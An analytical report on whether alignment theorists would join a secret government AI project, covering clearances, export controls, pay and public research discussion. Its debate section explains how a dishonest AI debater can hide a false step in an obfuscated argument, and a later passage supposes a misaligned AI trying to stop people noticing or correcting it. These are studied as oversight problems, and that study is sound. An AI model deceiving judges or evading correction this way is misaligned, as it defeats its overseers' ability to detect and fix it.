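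An unclassified team has more freedom in hiring. Federal hiring rules let agencies appoint a non-citizen when they cannot find a qualified citizen, though other laws limit which foreign nationals they may pay. Premise 4, that the rules would bar many key researchers, is therefore strong for a secret American project but much weaker for an open one.

### British vetting and residence

Britain puts more weight on where applicants have lived. Its vetting has no general citizenship requirement, though the government reserves some posts for British nationals. For the three levels above the basic check, officials usually want applicants to have lived in the country for a minimum period so that they have records to examine.

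| Level | What it is for | Usual UK residence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Identity, employment history, right to work and criminal record; the basic check for civil servants | No fixed minimum |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Posts close to public figures, or with access to places or information useful to terrorists | 3 years |
| Security Check | Regular access to Secret material | 5 years |
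| Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | 10 years |

A shorter period of UK residence does not always rule an applicant out, but a theorist who moved from California to London to join a Top Secret project would be at a large disadvantage to someone who had grown up in Leeds. The problem is smaller at AISI. In its 2025 job advertisements, AISI required only the baseline check for most posts, with a strong preference for people who could pass the Counter-Terrorist Check. It also encouraged applications from people who did not meet the civil service's standard nationality rules. An American or Indian theorist could therefore have had a realistic chance at AISI, whereas a British theorist could not get a clearance for a classified project in Washington.

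### Deemed exports and the June 2026 order

Foreign researchers can also lose access to AI models even when nothing is classified. Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons under these regulations, so a theorist with a green card may see export-controlled technology but still cannot get a clearance.

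On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two whole models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release them to any foreign person anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and barred its own foreign employees from them. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. The settlement covered only those two models, and Just Security warns that the government could impose the same controls on any laboratory's next model. According to The Information, officials had already considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea from a June executive order after the companies objected.

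A theorist who works only with definitions and proofs could have kept working during those eighteen days, but the order would have stopped a foreign theorist from checking whether one of the models behaved as a definition predicted. The order came without warning and applied to a private company, so foreign theorists cannot fully protect themselves from such restrictions by staying out of government.

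Even without such an order, a model's answers can contain controlled technical information. This is most likely in tests that try to elicit help with weapons or cyberattacks. A company can apply for a licence for each foreign employee who needs access to this information, but must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, who are the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers, according to Just Security. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

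Just Security recommends that companies match vetting to access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would also have their foreign contacts reviewed, and the few who could copy a model's weights would face something closer to a clearance investigation. A conceptual researcher would usually fall into the lightest category. The government may help with this vetting. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing companies secure their most advanced models, including through personnel vetting. If companies adopt such checks widely, their theorists will have less reason to turn down a government post because of the vetting.

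### Routes into government

LawAI identified three hiring routes that bypass the ordinary competition for federal jobs, and listed contracting as an alternative. Even the quicker hiring routes usually take three to six months.

| Route | Who is eligible | Main limits | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, after 90 days with that employer | Two years, with one extension of up to two more | The agency, the home employer or both |
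| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the right expertise | No work that the agency's regular staff do; normally two years at most if the person works more than half-time | The agency, unless the expert waives the pay |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to ordinary hiring | Depends on the provision; one covers only university faculty | From 60 days a year for urgent needs to four years for fellowships | The agency |
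| Contract | Employees of the contractor | Decisions reserved for officials; choosing a contractor can take up to two years | The contractor, out of the contract |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits many alignment theorists. It lets the government borrow a researcher who remains employed by a university or non-profit and returns there at the end. LawAI names Redwood Research among the organisations that would probably qualify. Companies are ineligible, which LawAI considers the route's biggest limitation because they employ so many of the relevant people. Independent researchers are also ineligible, so a theorist who lives on personal grants would first have to spend 90 days on an organisation's payroll.

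Expert appointments are open to independent and company researchers, but these appointees can't do regular employees' work, which would be a problem for a theory team. Once the agency had one permanent theorist working on definitions of honesty, for example, a lawyer could object to giving a consultant the same task. The Schedule A provision for faculty allows up to 130 working days a year, which would let a professor work with the team during summers and for a day or two a week the rest of the year.

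Formal hiring criteria may exclude some people who are eligible under the rules. LawAI notes that independent researchers in AI security sometimes have only a bachelor's degree, and government recruiters who expect a doctorate or a long résumé may overlook them. An agency could solve this by having someone who knows the field read the applicants' posts.

Contracts avoid most of these limits. Some agencies, including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, can also use research agreements called other transactions, which are exempt from the main procurement rules. These agreements are meant for research and prototypes, so LawAI doubts that they suit crisis staffing, but they fit a theory project well. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, cannot use them.

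### Company shares

Criminal law forbids federal employees to take a substantial part in a particular government matter that would directly and predictably affect their own or a spouse's finances. AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares or rights to future shares, and even unvested rights create a potential conflict. A researcher who joins the government may have to sell the shares, get a waiver or stay out of the matter.

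How much owning shares in an AI company restricts a theorist depends on the task. A proof about an abstract agent has no predictable effect on any one company's share price, but a judgment that a particular company's model is too dangerous to release does. Theorists with shares could therefore do much of a government team's conceptual work but might have to recuse themselves when the team applied it. The problem can also affect theorists who left a company for a non-profit but still own its shares.

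Agencies can relax some of the rules by designating a person a special government employee, who may serve up to 130 days a year and keep an outside salary. That person is still banned from working on matters that affect their own finances. The rules for federal employees generally don't apply to contractors' staff, although the agency has to watch for conflicts of interest in the contracting company.

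Former officials are also permanently banned from representing anyone before the government in a specific matter, such as a research programme, on which they worked substantially while in office. MIT's lawyers read this as barring a researcher who worked on a matter as a special government employee from working on it again at the university. LawAI thinks this reading may be overcautious. If other universities adopt it, a theorist who spends a summer on a line of research in government might be unable to continue it on returning to campus.

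### Pay

Most US civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, a national pay scale with supplements for expensive cities. LawAI puts the top base salary at about $163,000 in 2025, which is also the limit for experts and consultants. With the city supplement, the ceiling for 2026 is $197,200. Agencies can get permission to pay up to $253,100 for a limited number of posts they designate as critical. Federally funded research centres and most national laboratories set their own salaries because contractors run them.

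| Employer | Annual pay |
| --- | --- |
| US civil service, ordinary ceiling, 2026 | $197,200 |
| US civil service, critical posts, 2026 | Up to $253,100 |
| AISI, most technical offers, 2025 | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Alignment Research Center, theoretical researchers, 2023 | $150,000 to $400,000 for most people |
| Frontier AI companies, top researchers, 2025 | More than $1 million, sometimes more than $10 million |

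The AISI range comes from its advertisements and includes an allowance for technical staff on top of the civil service salary. At $1.30 to the pound, the range is about $85,000 to $190,000. The Alignment Research Center is a Californian non-profit that works on alignment theory, so its advertised pay is a good guide to what an American theorist outside the companies could earn. The company figures, from LawAI, are for the best-paid researchers in AI as a whole, and many alignment researchers at those companies earn less.

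A company researcher earning $1 million would take a pay cut of about 80 percent to work at the ordinary federal pay ceiling. A theorist at the top of the non-profit range would lose about half, but theorists at the bottom and most postdoctoral researchers would get a raise. LawAI also expects non-profit staff to be easier to recruit because of their public-interest ethos and, on average, lower pay expectations. Some of them have presumably turned down company salaries already, so the gap between government and company pay is a poor predictor of whether they would take a government job.

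The comparison may be too favourable to government, because frontier companies also hire alignment researchers, and a theorist ready to leave a non-profit can compare the government's offer with theirs. If the theorist joined the non-profit for the freedom to choose problems and publish, a post with prepublication review would take away that freedom without offering higher pay in return. Except for theorists at companies, pay alone is weak evidence for premise 5, that many eligible theorists would decline.

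### One theorist's calendar and pay

A hypothetical American theorist earns $220,000 at a non-profit in Berkeley, owns no company shares and has never had a clearance. On January 4, 2027, the non-profit and a federal agency start the paperwork to lend the theorist to the agency for two years under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The theorist submits the security questionnaire the same day.

If the paperwork takes the usual three to six months, the theorist can start unclassified work between early April and early July 2027. A Top Secret clearance that took 243 days, the average for contractors, would arrive on September 4, 2027, so a theorist who started in April would spend the first five of the loan's 24 months without access to the project's secrets. If the agency waited for the loan agreement before it began vetting, the clearance would arrive between early December 2027 and early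 March 2028, about eight months into the loan. If an intelligence agency let nobody start without full clearance and took nine to twelve months to grant it, the theorist would start between October 2027 and January 2028, assuming vetting began in January 2027.

A theorist on loan need not lose any pay, because the non-profit would keep paying the $220,000 salary and the agency could reimburse all, some or none of it. The same person would earn $22,800 a year less, or about 10 percent, in an ordinary federal post at the 2026 pay ceiling, and $57,000 less as a consultant on $163,000.

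A colleague who earns $1 million at a frontier company could not use the loan. An ordinary appointment would cost this colleague about $1.6 million over two years, and the colleague would have to give up the company shares unless the work did not affect the company's interests. If the government instead gave the company a contract, as the US-China commission proposed, the colleague could keep the salary and the shares would cause much less difficulty, but the clearance would take just as long.

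If the Berkeley theorist were a Canadian on a work visa, none of these arrangements would lead to a clearance. Even with a green card, the theorist would normally have to wait five years to apply for citizenship. Until then, an American agency could offer only unclassified work, if it could hire the theorist at all. AISI, however, might be able to offer a job immediately.

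## How much conceptual alignment research depends on public discussion

Losing the Alignment Forum would harm a government theory team only if conceptual work suffers without public discussion (premise 3). One way to test this is to count how much of the field's theory appears on forums and how much in papers. Another is to follow a single idea over several years and see who improved it and whether they did so in public.

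### Forum posts and papers

*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. Posts made up about three quarters of the total. Theoretical work tended to go to the Forum and applied work to arXiv. According to the paper, researchers spread their ideas over several media to exchange them faster, and also used semi-public drafts and chats.

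These figures overstate the Forum's share of the work, because a post may take an afternoon while a paper may take a year. They are also weak evidence that the work depends on the Forum, since theorists who post there for convenience might do equally good work without it.

Most newer surveys are less useful here because they leave out the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed research found in a search on November 1, 2023. It excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, although it describes them as central platforms for some communities. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by starting with about 350 and adding safety papers that cited at least three of those. This method seldom picks up blog posts. After several commenters pointed this out, the trader began adding forum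 posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) draws on all Alignment Forum posts and every arXiv paper on alignment, but it is a directory of about 800 links and does not compare the number of posts with the number of papers.

Most theory still seems to appear outside the three main machine-learning conferences. Those conferences accepted 2,328 AI safety papers between 2019 and mid-2026, according to an automated classification of titles and abstracts. Only 27 of them, about 1 percent, were on agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them, while 657 were on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Some theory falls under other headings, such as the supervision of advanced AI, so 27 undercounts conceptual work as a whole.

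### A problem with AI debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AIs argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it. The three researchers hoped that an honest debater could always point to a flaw in a dishonest argument. The debaters would then break the disputed step into smaller ones until they reached one the person could check.

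Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate by having people play the AIs and argue about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their formal example starts with a false claim, F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false, and if A is false, it is the first. The honest debater knows that F is false but does not know which assertion to attack. The dishonest debater can split each assertion the same way, and after ten rounds the argument has 1,024 steps, only one of which is false. A judge who checked 20 steps at random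 would find the false one about 2 percent of the time.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments can also be long. A dishonest opponent can claim that a correct proof must contain an error somewhere, and the honest debater may be unable to vouch for every step. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem, but they concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few errors.

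### The 2025 repair

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two AIs different jobs, so that the honest one no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, assuming that the earlier ones are.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its estimate is too high, too low or correct.
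4. The two repeat the process on that subclaim, for a fixed number of rounds, and a person judges the last one directly.

In each round, the judge also checks whether the new estimates fit the estimator's earlier estimate for the larger claim. If the prover predicted an error, it gains points when the estimator erred in that direction and loses points otherwise. If it said the estimate was correct, it scores nothing. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's. The points available increase so steeply each round that one correctly predicted error outweighs the scores from all earlier rounds.

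In the example with F, the estimator can give A a probability of 50 percent and, assuming A, give "if A, then F" a probability of zero. Together these imply that F is false, so the estimates are consistent. The prover can gain only by identifying whether 50 percent is too high or too low for A. If it has no information about whether A is true, it will be wrong half the time, so its expected score is zero. The estimator has then defeated the argument without identifying which of the two claims was false. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved a general version of this result for an estimator with about as much computing power as the prover.

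The protocol works less well for honest provers. Suppose a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them necessary. A dishonest estimator can give each step a 99 percent chance of being correct, given the earlier ones, and so give the whole proof only a 37 percent chance. No single estimate contains a large error for the prover to point to. The protocol therefore works for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors about its parts do not change the conclusion. An argument with many independent pieces of evidence can meet this condition. If no stable argument exists, an AI still gains nothing by lying, but an honest AI may be unable to establish the truth. Whether most important questions have stable arguments is an open problem.

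*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The protocol covers exactly the same class of stable problems, so the rest of the 2020 problem remains unsolved.

### What public comment contributed

The problem first came up in private. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general difficulty several years earlier, and they link to a document about it, which a reader found was not public. The new finding in 2020 was that human debaters could often create the difficulty on purpose. A few months later, the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) interviewed Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, about the work. In the post, Barnes and Christiano thank 17 people for help, including Irving, who commented on a draft.

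Public comments on the 2020 post mostly prompted the team to explain its work, and none overturned the main finding. One reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's unsupported statements. The team replied that this would work for arguments short enough to write out, and was close to how it expected to run debates in practice. Another reader asked whether other experts could find the flaw in one of the physics arguments, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

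Publishing the problem probably mattered more than the comments did. Dozens of later posts and comments link to the post. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who is not among the people thanked in 2020, wrote about the problem in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* in June 2024. He and Irving published the partial solution a year later. If OpenAI had kept the finding secret, fewer people could have worked on it. But Irving already knew about the problem and could have told Brown-Cohen privately, so the post may not have been necessary for the partial solution.

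The solution was also developed before the public saw it, without help from strangers on the Forum. Irving works at UK AISI, whose *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relied on a "forthcoming" protocol that was believed to evade obfuscated arguments. AISI posted the sketch on LessWrong on May 8, 2025, and the protocol followed on June 17 as part of AISI's series of posts on debate.

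The protocol post drew 17 comments from six people, and Irving wrote seven of them. Barnes admired the mathematics but objected to the title of the accompanying paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), because the result avoids obfuscation only for stable arguments and, in Barnes's view, did not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Replying to another reader, Barnes added that the definition of stability seemed to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step. This criticism is useful to anyone who might rely on the protocol after reading only the title. Barnes had already set out the main point in a document written during a discussion with Irving and others, so the criticism did not come purely from the Forum.

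A pseudonymous commenter, Gurkenglas, raised the point that a closed team would be most likely to miss, asking what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving answered that the two AIs have access to the same heuristics, or rules of thumb, which the paper models as a shared set of functions. If the prover were a much stronger model, the result would not hold. Gurkenglas replied that the post did not mention this. Irving agreed, was surprised that the word "heuristic" did not appear in the final text, and explained that the researchers had taken the assumption for granted for years. The theorem did not change, but readers learned about a condition that an engineer would need to check before using it.

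Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if human judges had a systematic bias, such as rating all pleasant claims as probable. Irving agreed that this was a big issue and pointed to another post about it. Jacob Pfau and Barnes disagreed about how much the new result should change researchers' minds. When the discussion turned to the design of experiments, Irving asked them to talk directly, and Barnes agreed, so part of the public discussion moved back into private.

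In this case, public readers clarified the limits of a small group's result. Other theoretical work may depend on public comments more than debate does, because debate's central results are theorems. A stranger's counterexample may be the only test of a proposed definition of honesty before someone relies on it.

### Private discussion between organisations

Theorists also exchange ideas in shared documents, chat groups, workshops and offices. In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at different alignment organisations, argued on Slack about the field's prospects, and the transcript was published only afterwards. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk at an event run by the non-profit FAR.AI, presented an unfinished debate agenda. The speaker credited a collaborator at Anthropic with writing it up and traced it to the 2018 proposal and to related work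 by Irving, Barnes and others. Few such conversations are publicly recorded, which makes the Forum look more important than it is.

This evidence weakens the claim that theorists need public discussion, but it does not show that they could work well under secrecy. Most of these private conversations are between people at different organisations. A researcher can send a draft to a friend at another organisation and get an objection the same day. If the draft were classified, both would need clearances, a need to know and access to an approved system. A secret project would therefore lose much of the private discussion as well as the public comments.

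It could replace some of that loss by clearing a panel of outside critics. Ten well-chosen people might have supplied most of the criticism in the debate example, since Barnes was an obvious person to ask, but whoever chose them would probably not have thought of Gurkenglas. The panel would also not help newcomers, who cannot take up a problem that a secret team never publishes. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the Alignment Forum's founders wanted it to bring in new researchers as well as let the leading ones talk to each other.

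In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that works on alignment theory, announced that it had chosen to keep most new results private by default. Its leaders worried that a better understanding of AI could help people build more powerful systems. They also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first asking whether each one was safe to share, and to spend less time writing for outsiders. Two years later, MIRI said that its main private research programme had made too little progress and that it was changing course. A former researcher complained that staff were not supposed to ask each other what they were working on. In this person's view, the rule hid almost nothing a rival could use and served to isolate people. Others replied that such rules are normal in classified government work, and that some MIRI researchers seemed to prefer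 saying nothing to working out what they were allowed to say.

The disappointing result could have had many causes besides secrecy. The problem may have been too hard, the approach wrong or the team too small, and MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about other people's public alignment research. Some MIRI theorists continued to publish, including Garrabrant and Demski, whose *Embedded Agency* appeared in the same autumn. But they were working on different problems, so their output does not show what the private team would have achieved in the open. Outsiders also have not seen the private team's results, so they cannot judge them. MIRI's experience shows that theorists may accept secrecy voluntarily, but it is very weak evidence about how secrecy affects their work.

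### Limits on what company researchers can say

A theorist who turns down a secret government post may instead join an AI company, which also keeps some of its research secret. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) surveys the published research of three leading companies, so it could not cover their unpublished work. The possible reasons it gives for not publishing include the risk of helping competitors and the effort of writing a paper.

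OpenAI announced on October 9, 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026), and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

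Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Either way, a safety researcher can lose their job over a disagreement about what they may share with an outside evaluator. A cautious colleague might then share fewer drafts, even harmless ones, with people outside the company.

Anthropic let METR see internal data for an assessment of its AI progress. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up, so readers could not check much of the reasoning behind the estimate. Although the redactions concerned the pace of AI development rather than alignment theory, readers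 would have the same problem with a government theorist's paper that depended on classified test results.

How much a theorist would lose by joining a secret project therefore depends on where they would otherwise work. Someone at a non-profit who posts drafts every week would lose a great deal. Someone at a company who already needs permission to share a draft would lose less, though the government's lifelong agreements and criminal penalties are harsher than a company's rules. A company can also decide for itself to publish a theoretical result, as OpenAI did with the obfuscated arguments problem, while a contractor has no such choice about classified results.

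### Whether a few dozen people are enough

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy is dangerous whether a company or a government imposes it. He expects the first AGI to be a closely guarded secret for some months. Only a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether it was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each one might leak.

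Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where some physicists worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did calculations, argued and decided that the test was safe. An AGI project would face decisions with similar stakes but would have to rely more on speculation and less on calculation. In the most dangerous failures, the AI would try to stop people from noticing or correcting the problem. A small group in a hurry might miss such a failure, particularly if its members wanted to believe that their methods had worked.

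Kokotajlo once opposed openness, expecting it to intensify the race between developers, but now thinks they will race almost as hard anyway. The proposed compromise would keep model weights secret but open up most safety work. A company would publish its best internal scores and a safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe enough. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without prior approval. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem.

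A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that this much openness would speed up other American companies and open-source developers by showing them which research directions worked and attracting investment. Kokotajlo had argued that China would learn the main facts by spying anyway, but the reader did not expect American companies to spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union had spied on the Manhattan Project. The reader also worried about misuse, but after another commenter pointed to monitoring, agreed that it could work well if each researcher had a limited allowance and people audited about 0.1 percent of the conversations. The first objection remained partly unresolved because nobody knew whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety.

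Kokotajlo's argument is about judging a particular AI system, which requires experiments as well as theory. For theory alone, a few dozen people may be enough. Barnes and Christiano thanked 17 people in 2020, and only six took part in the public discussion of the 2025 protocol. But these people worked for different organisations and joined in because the problem interested them. In a secret project, the few dozen would share an employer and a deadline, and some would be judging methods their own careers depended on. A safety case also has to hold up against objections that nobody on the team has thought of, and having more readers makes it more likely that someone will raise them.

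People who favour a national project reply that companies can do little with a correct warning. If a leading company discovers that its AI is dangerously misaligned, it can stop its own work, but its rivals may continue. Its main option then is to persuade the government to intervene. A government that ran the project would see the evidence directly. It could delay the next model, tighten security so that a thief could not take the lead during a pause, and seek an agreement with other countries. Much would depend on which officials were in charge. Some have managed nuclear deterrence cautiously for decades, but in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to support rebels in Nicaragua.

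Isolation might make a government team less likely to find a fatal flaw in a safety method, but the team might also be better able to get developers to stop using the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open team has an 80 percent chance of finding the flaw and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of getting every developer to stop. It prevents the disaster 16 percent of the time. An isolated government team with a 40 percent chance of finding the flaw and a 60 percent chance of getting the method stopped prevents the disaster 24 percent of the time, despite doing worse research. If isolation cut its chance of finding the flaw to 20 percent, it would succeed only 12 percent of the time, and the open team would be the better choice. A government could try to get both advantages by leaving the theorists in the open and giving them a direct route to the officials who can stop the project.

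## Models and experiments on research groups that share less

In several mathematical models and some experiments with people, groups whose members see less of each other's work find better answers, though they usually take longer. If this also held for conceptual alignment research, premise 3, that the work suffers without public discussion, would be wrong or at least too simple. But the results depend on who withholds what from whom. Secrecy rules might let a government theory team read outside work but not reply to it, cut the team off in both directions, or divide a project into compartments.

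### Zollman's model

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied it to science. Medical researchers choose between an old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse:

1. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
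2. Each uses the treatment they think better. Everyone already knows how well the old one works, so only the people using the new one produce useful evidence.
3. Researchers look at their own results and those of their contacts, and revise their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until everyone has gone back to the old treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure that the new one is better.

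If the new treatment is worse, the people using it eventually find out. If it is better but the first results are unlucky, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers in which the new treatment is better. An experiment has a 60 percent chance of a good result if the new treatment is better and a 40 percent chance if it is worse. Only C and D favour the new treatment, so only they test it, and both get bad results. Each bad result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds (0.4 divided by 0.6). D's odds fall from 1.94 to 1.29 after D's own result, and to 0.86 after C's, so D now prefers the old treatment because the odds are below 1.

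| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If the four share their results, they all abandon the better treatment after one round. The chance of two bad results is 16 percent. If D does not hear from C, D tries again.

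Suppose the researchers continue for as long as it takes, with the same chances in every experiment. Their long-run risk of losing the better treatment depends on how they share:

- **All four share every result:** 44 percent. Testing ends once bad results outnumber good ones by two, because even D then gives up.
- **D works alone:** also 44 percent, for the same reason.
- **C and D work separately and share their results once either is sure:** 30 percent. C has a 67 percent risk of giving up and D a 44 percent risk, and the group fails only if both do.

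So D gains nothing by working alone and takes longer because nobody else is running experiments. The group benefits because it makes two independent attempts and the researchers later talk. A secret team that never reported back would add an independent attempt, but the rest of the field could not learn from it.

Zollman also simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, 10,000 times for each arrangement. Groups in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results, were more reliable than groups where everyone saw all the results, but much slower. Zollman then tried every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one link would have split the group in two. When accuracy matters more than speed, Zollman recommends limiting information "without making the network disconnected".

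A 2010 version of the model, in which researchers could hold a wider range of beliefs about the new method's success rate, gave similar results. Zollman also found that stubborn researchers could have the same benefit as sparse links, because they kept testing a method after a few bad results. But when the group had both sparse links and very stubborn members, it kept disagreeing and never settled on the truth. An isolated team that is also very sure of its approach could have the same problem.

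### How far the result extends

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of Zollman's simulations with different numbers. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 50 percent and the new one 50.1 percent, so misleading results were common. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

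The advantage of fewer links also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better method in every run and the fully connected group in 99.12 percent of runs. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that fewer links help only when there are few researchers, little data and two methods of nearly equal quality.

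Alignment theory may well meet the first two conditions, since few people work on any one problem and a theoretical idea may go years without a decisive test. The third condition fits less well. In Zollman's simulations, a group that settles on the wrong method loses one success in a thousand trials, but two alignment approaches can look equally promising for years even though one would work and the other would fail badly.

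Even when a problem is hard enough for less communication to help, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. Researchers can keep working on approaches that look less promising, or the field can demand more evidence before it accepts or drops a theory. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, researchers sometimes try the method they think is worse. Fully connected groups did better than rings when researchers did this 35 percent of the time, but worse when they did it 5 percent of the time. A government could get this kind of variety by funding several teams with rival approaches and letting them all publish. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (2024) also treats sparse networks as one of many ways to keep a group from agreeing too early.

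### Experiments with people

Most research problems have more than two possible answers, so some studies represent a problem as a hilly landscape. Each point is a possible solution, and its height shows how well that solution works. A person who accepts only small improvements can get stuck on a low hill. In a simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, groups whose members saw only a few neighbours' solutions did better in the long run than groups whose members saw everyone's.

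Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite with human participants. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched for a good solution and saw each other's results through different networks. Groups did better when information could travel between members in few steps, even though the problem had features that researchers expected to favour slower networks.

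The findings may conflict partly because the tasks differed. Participants in Mason and Watts's experiments searched a map on which they could jump to any point, so a lucky guess could move a group off a poor solution. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, used a task in which each discovery depended on earlier ones. Players combined ingredients into a remedy for a virus. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies needed advanced ingredients from both.

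The players were 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* They worked in groups of six and had 72 trials each. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone's remedies. The other groups were split into three pairs, and from the 36th trial onwards a player occasionally visited another pair. Seven of the twelve partly connected groups reached the advanced ingredients on both paths, and all seven combined them. None of the twelve fully connected groups reached both, although they scored better early on. Their members quickly copied the best remedy and then had little reason to try the other path.

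The separation did not always help. Of the five partly connected groups that failed, three had all their pairs on the same path from the start. The other two had pairs on different paths until the visits led everyone to the same one. Derex and Boyd also warn that players in the experiment could learn each other's discoveries very easily. In real life, small isolated groups may lose skills, so some contact is probably better than none. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) likewise found that an intermediate amount of separation worked best.

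Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested people with more relevant skills. They recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians to build predictive models in eight trials, each comparing two groups. In one problem, participants chose among 14 variables to predict a large company's weekly sales, which gave 16,384 possible models. Members of one group could see the best four solutions from anyone in the group, and members of the other could see only the solutions of four neighbours, so everyone saw the same number.

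After the first round, the average solution was 69 percent better in the fully connected groups. By the end of the 15 rounds, the sparse groups had won all eight trials, and their best solutions were 20 percent better on average. They found the best possible solution in four trials, which no fully connected group did. Members of the two kinds of group tried new solutions equally often, but in the sparse groups they started from more varied positions. The software pushed people to keep only improvements, so the result may not apply to researchers willing to pursue an idea that initially looks worse.

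The effect of sharing less also depends on how people copy each other. In the simulations in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), sparse groups did better than well-connected ones when members copied the most successful person they could see, but worse when members copied the most common solution. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between studies to what a task rewards. Sparse networks tend to help when a group needs to search widely, and dense ones when it needs to refine a solution it already has. Conceptual alignment research still has to find its basic definitions, so it probably needs more searching than refining.

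### Sharing drafts or only finished work

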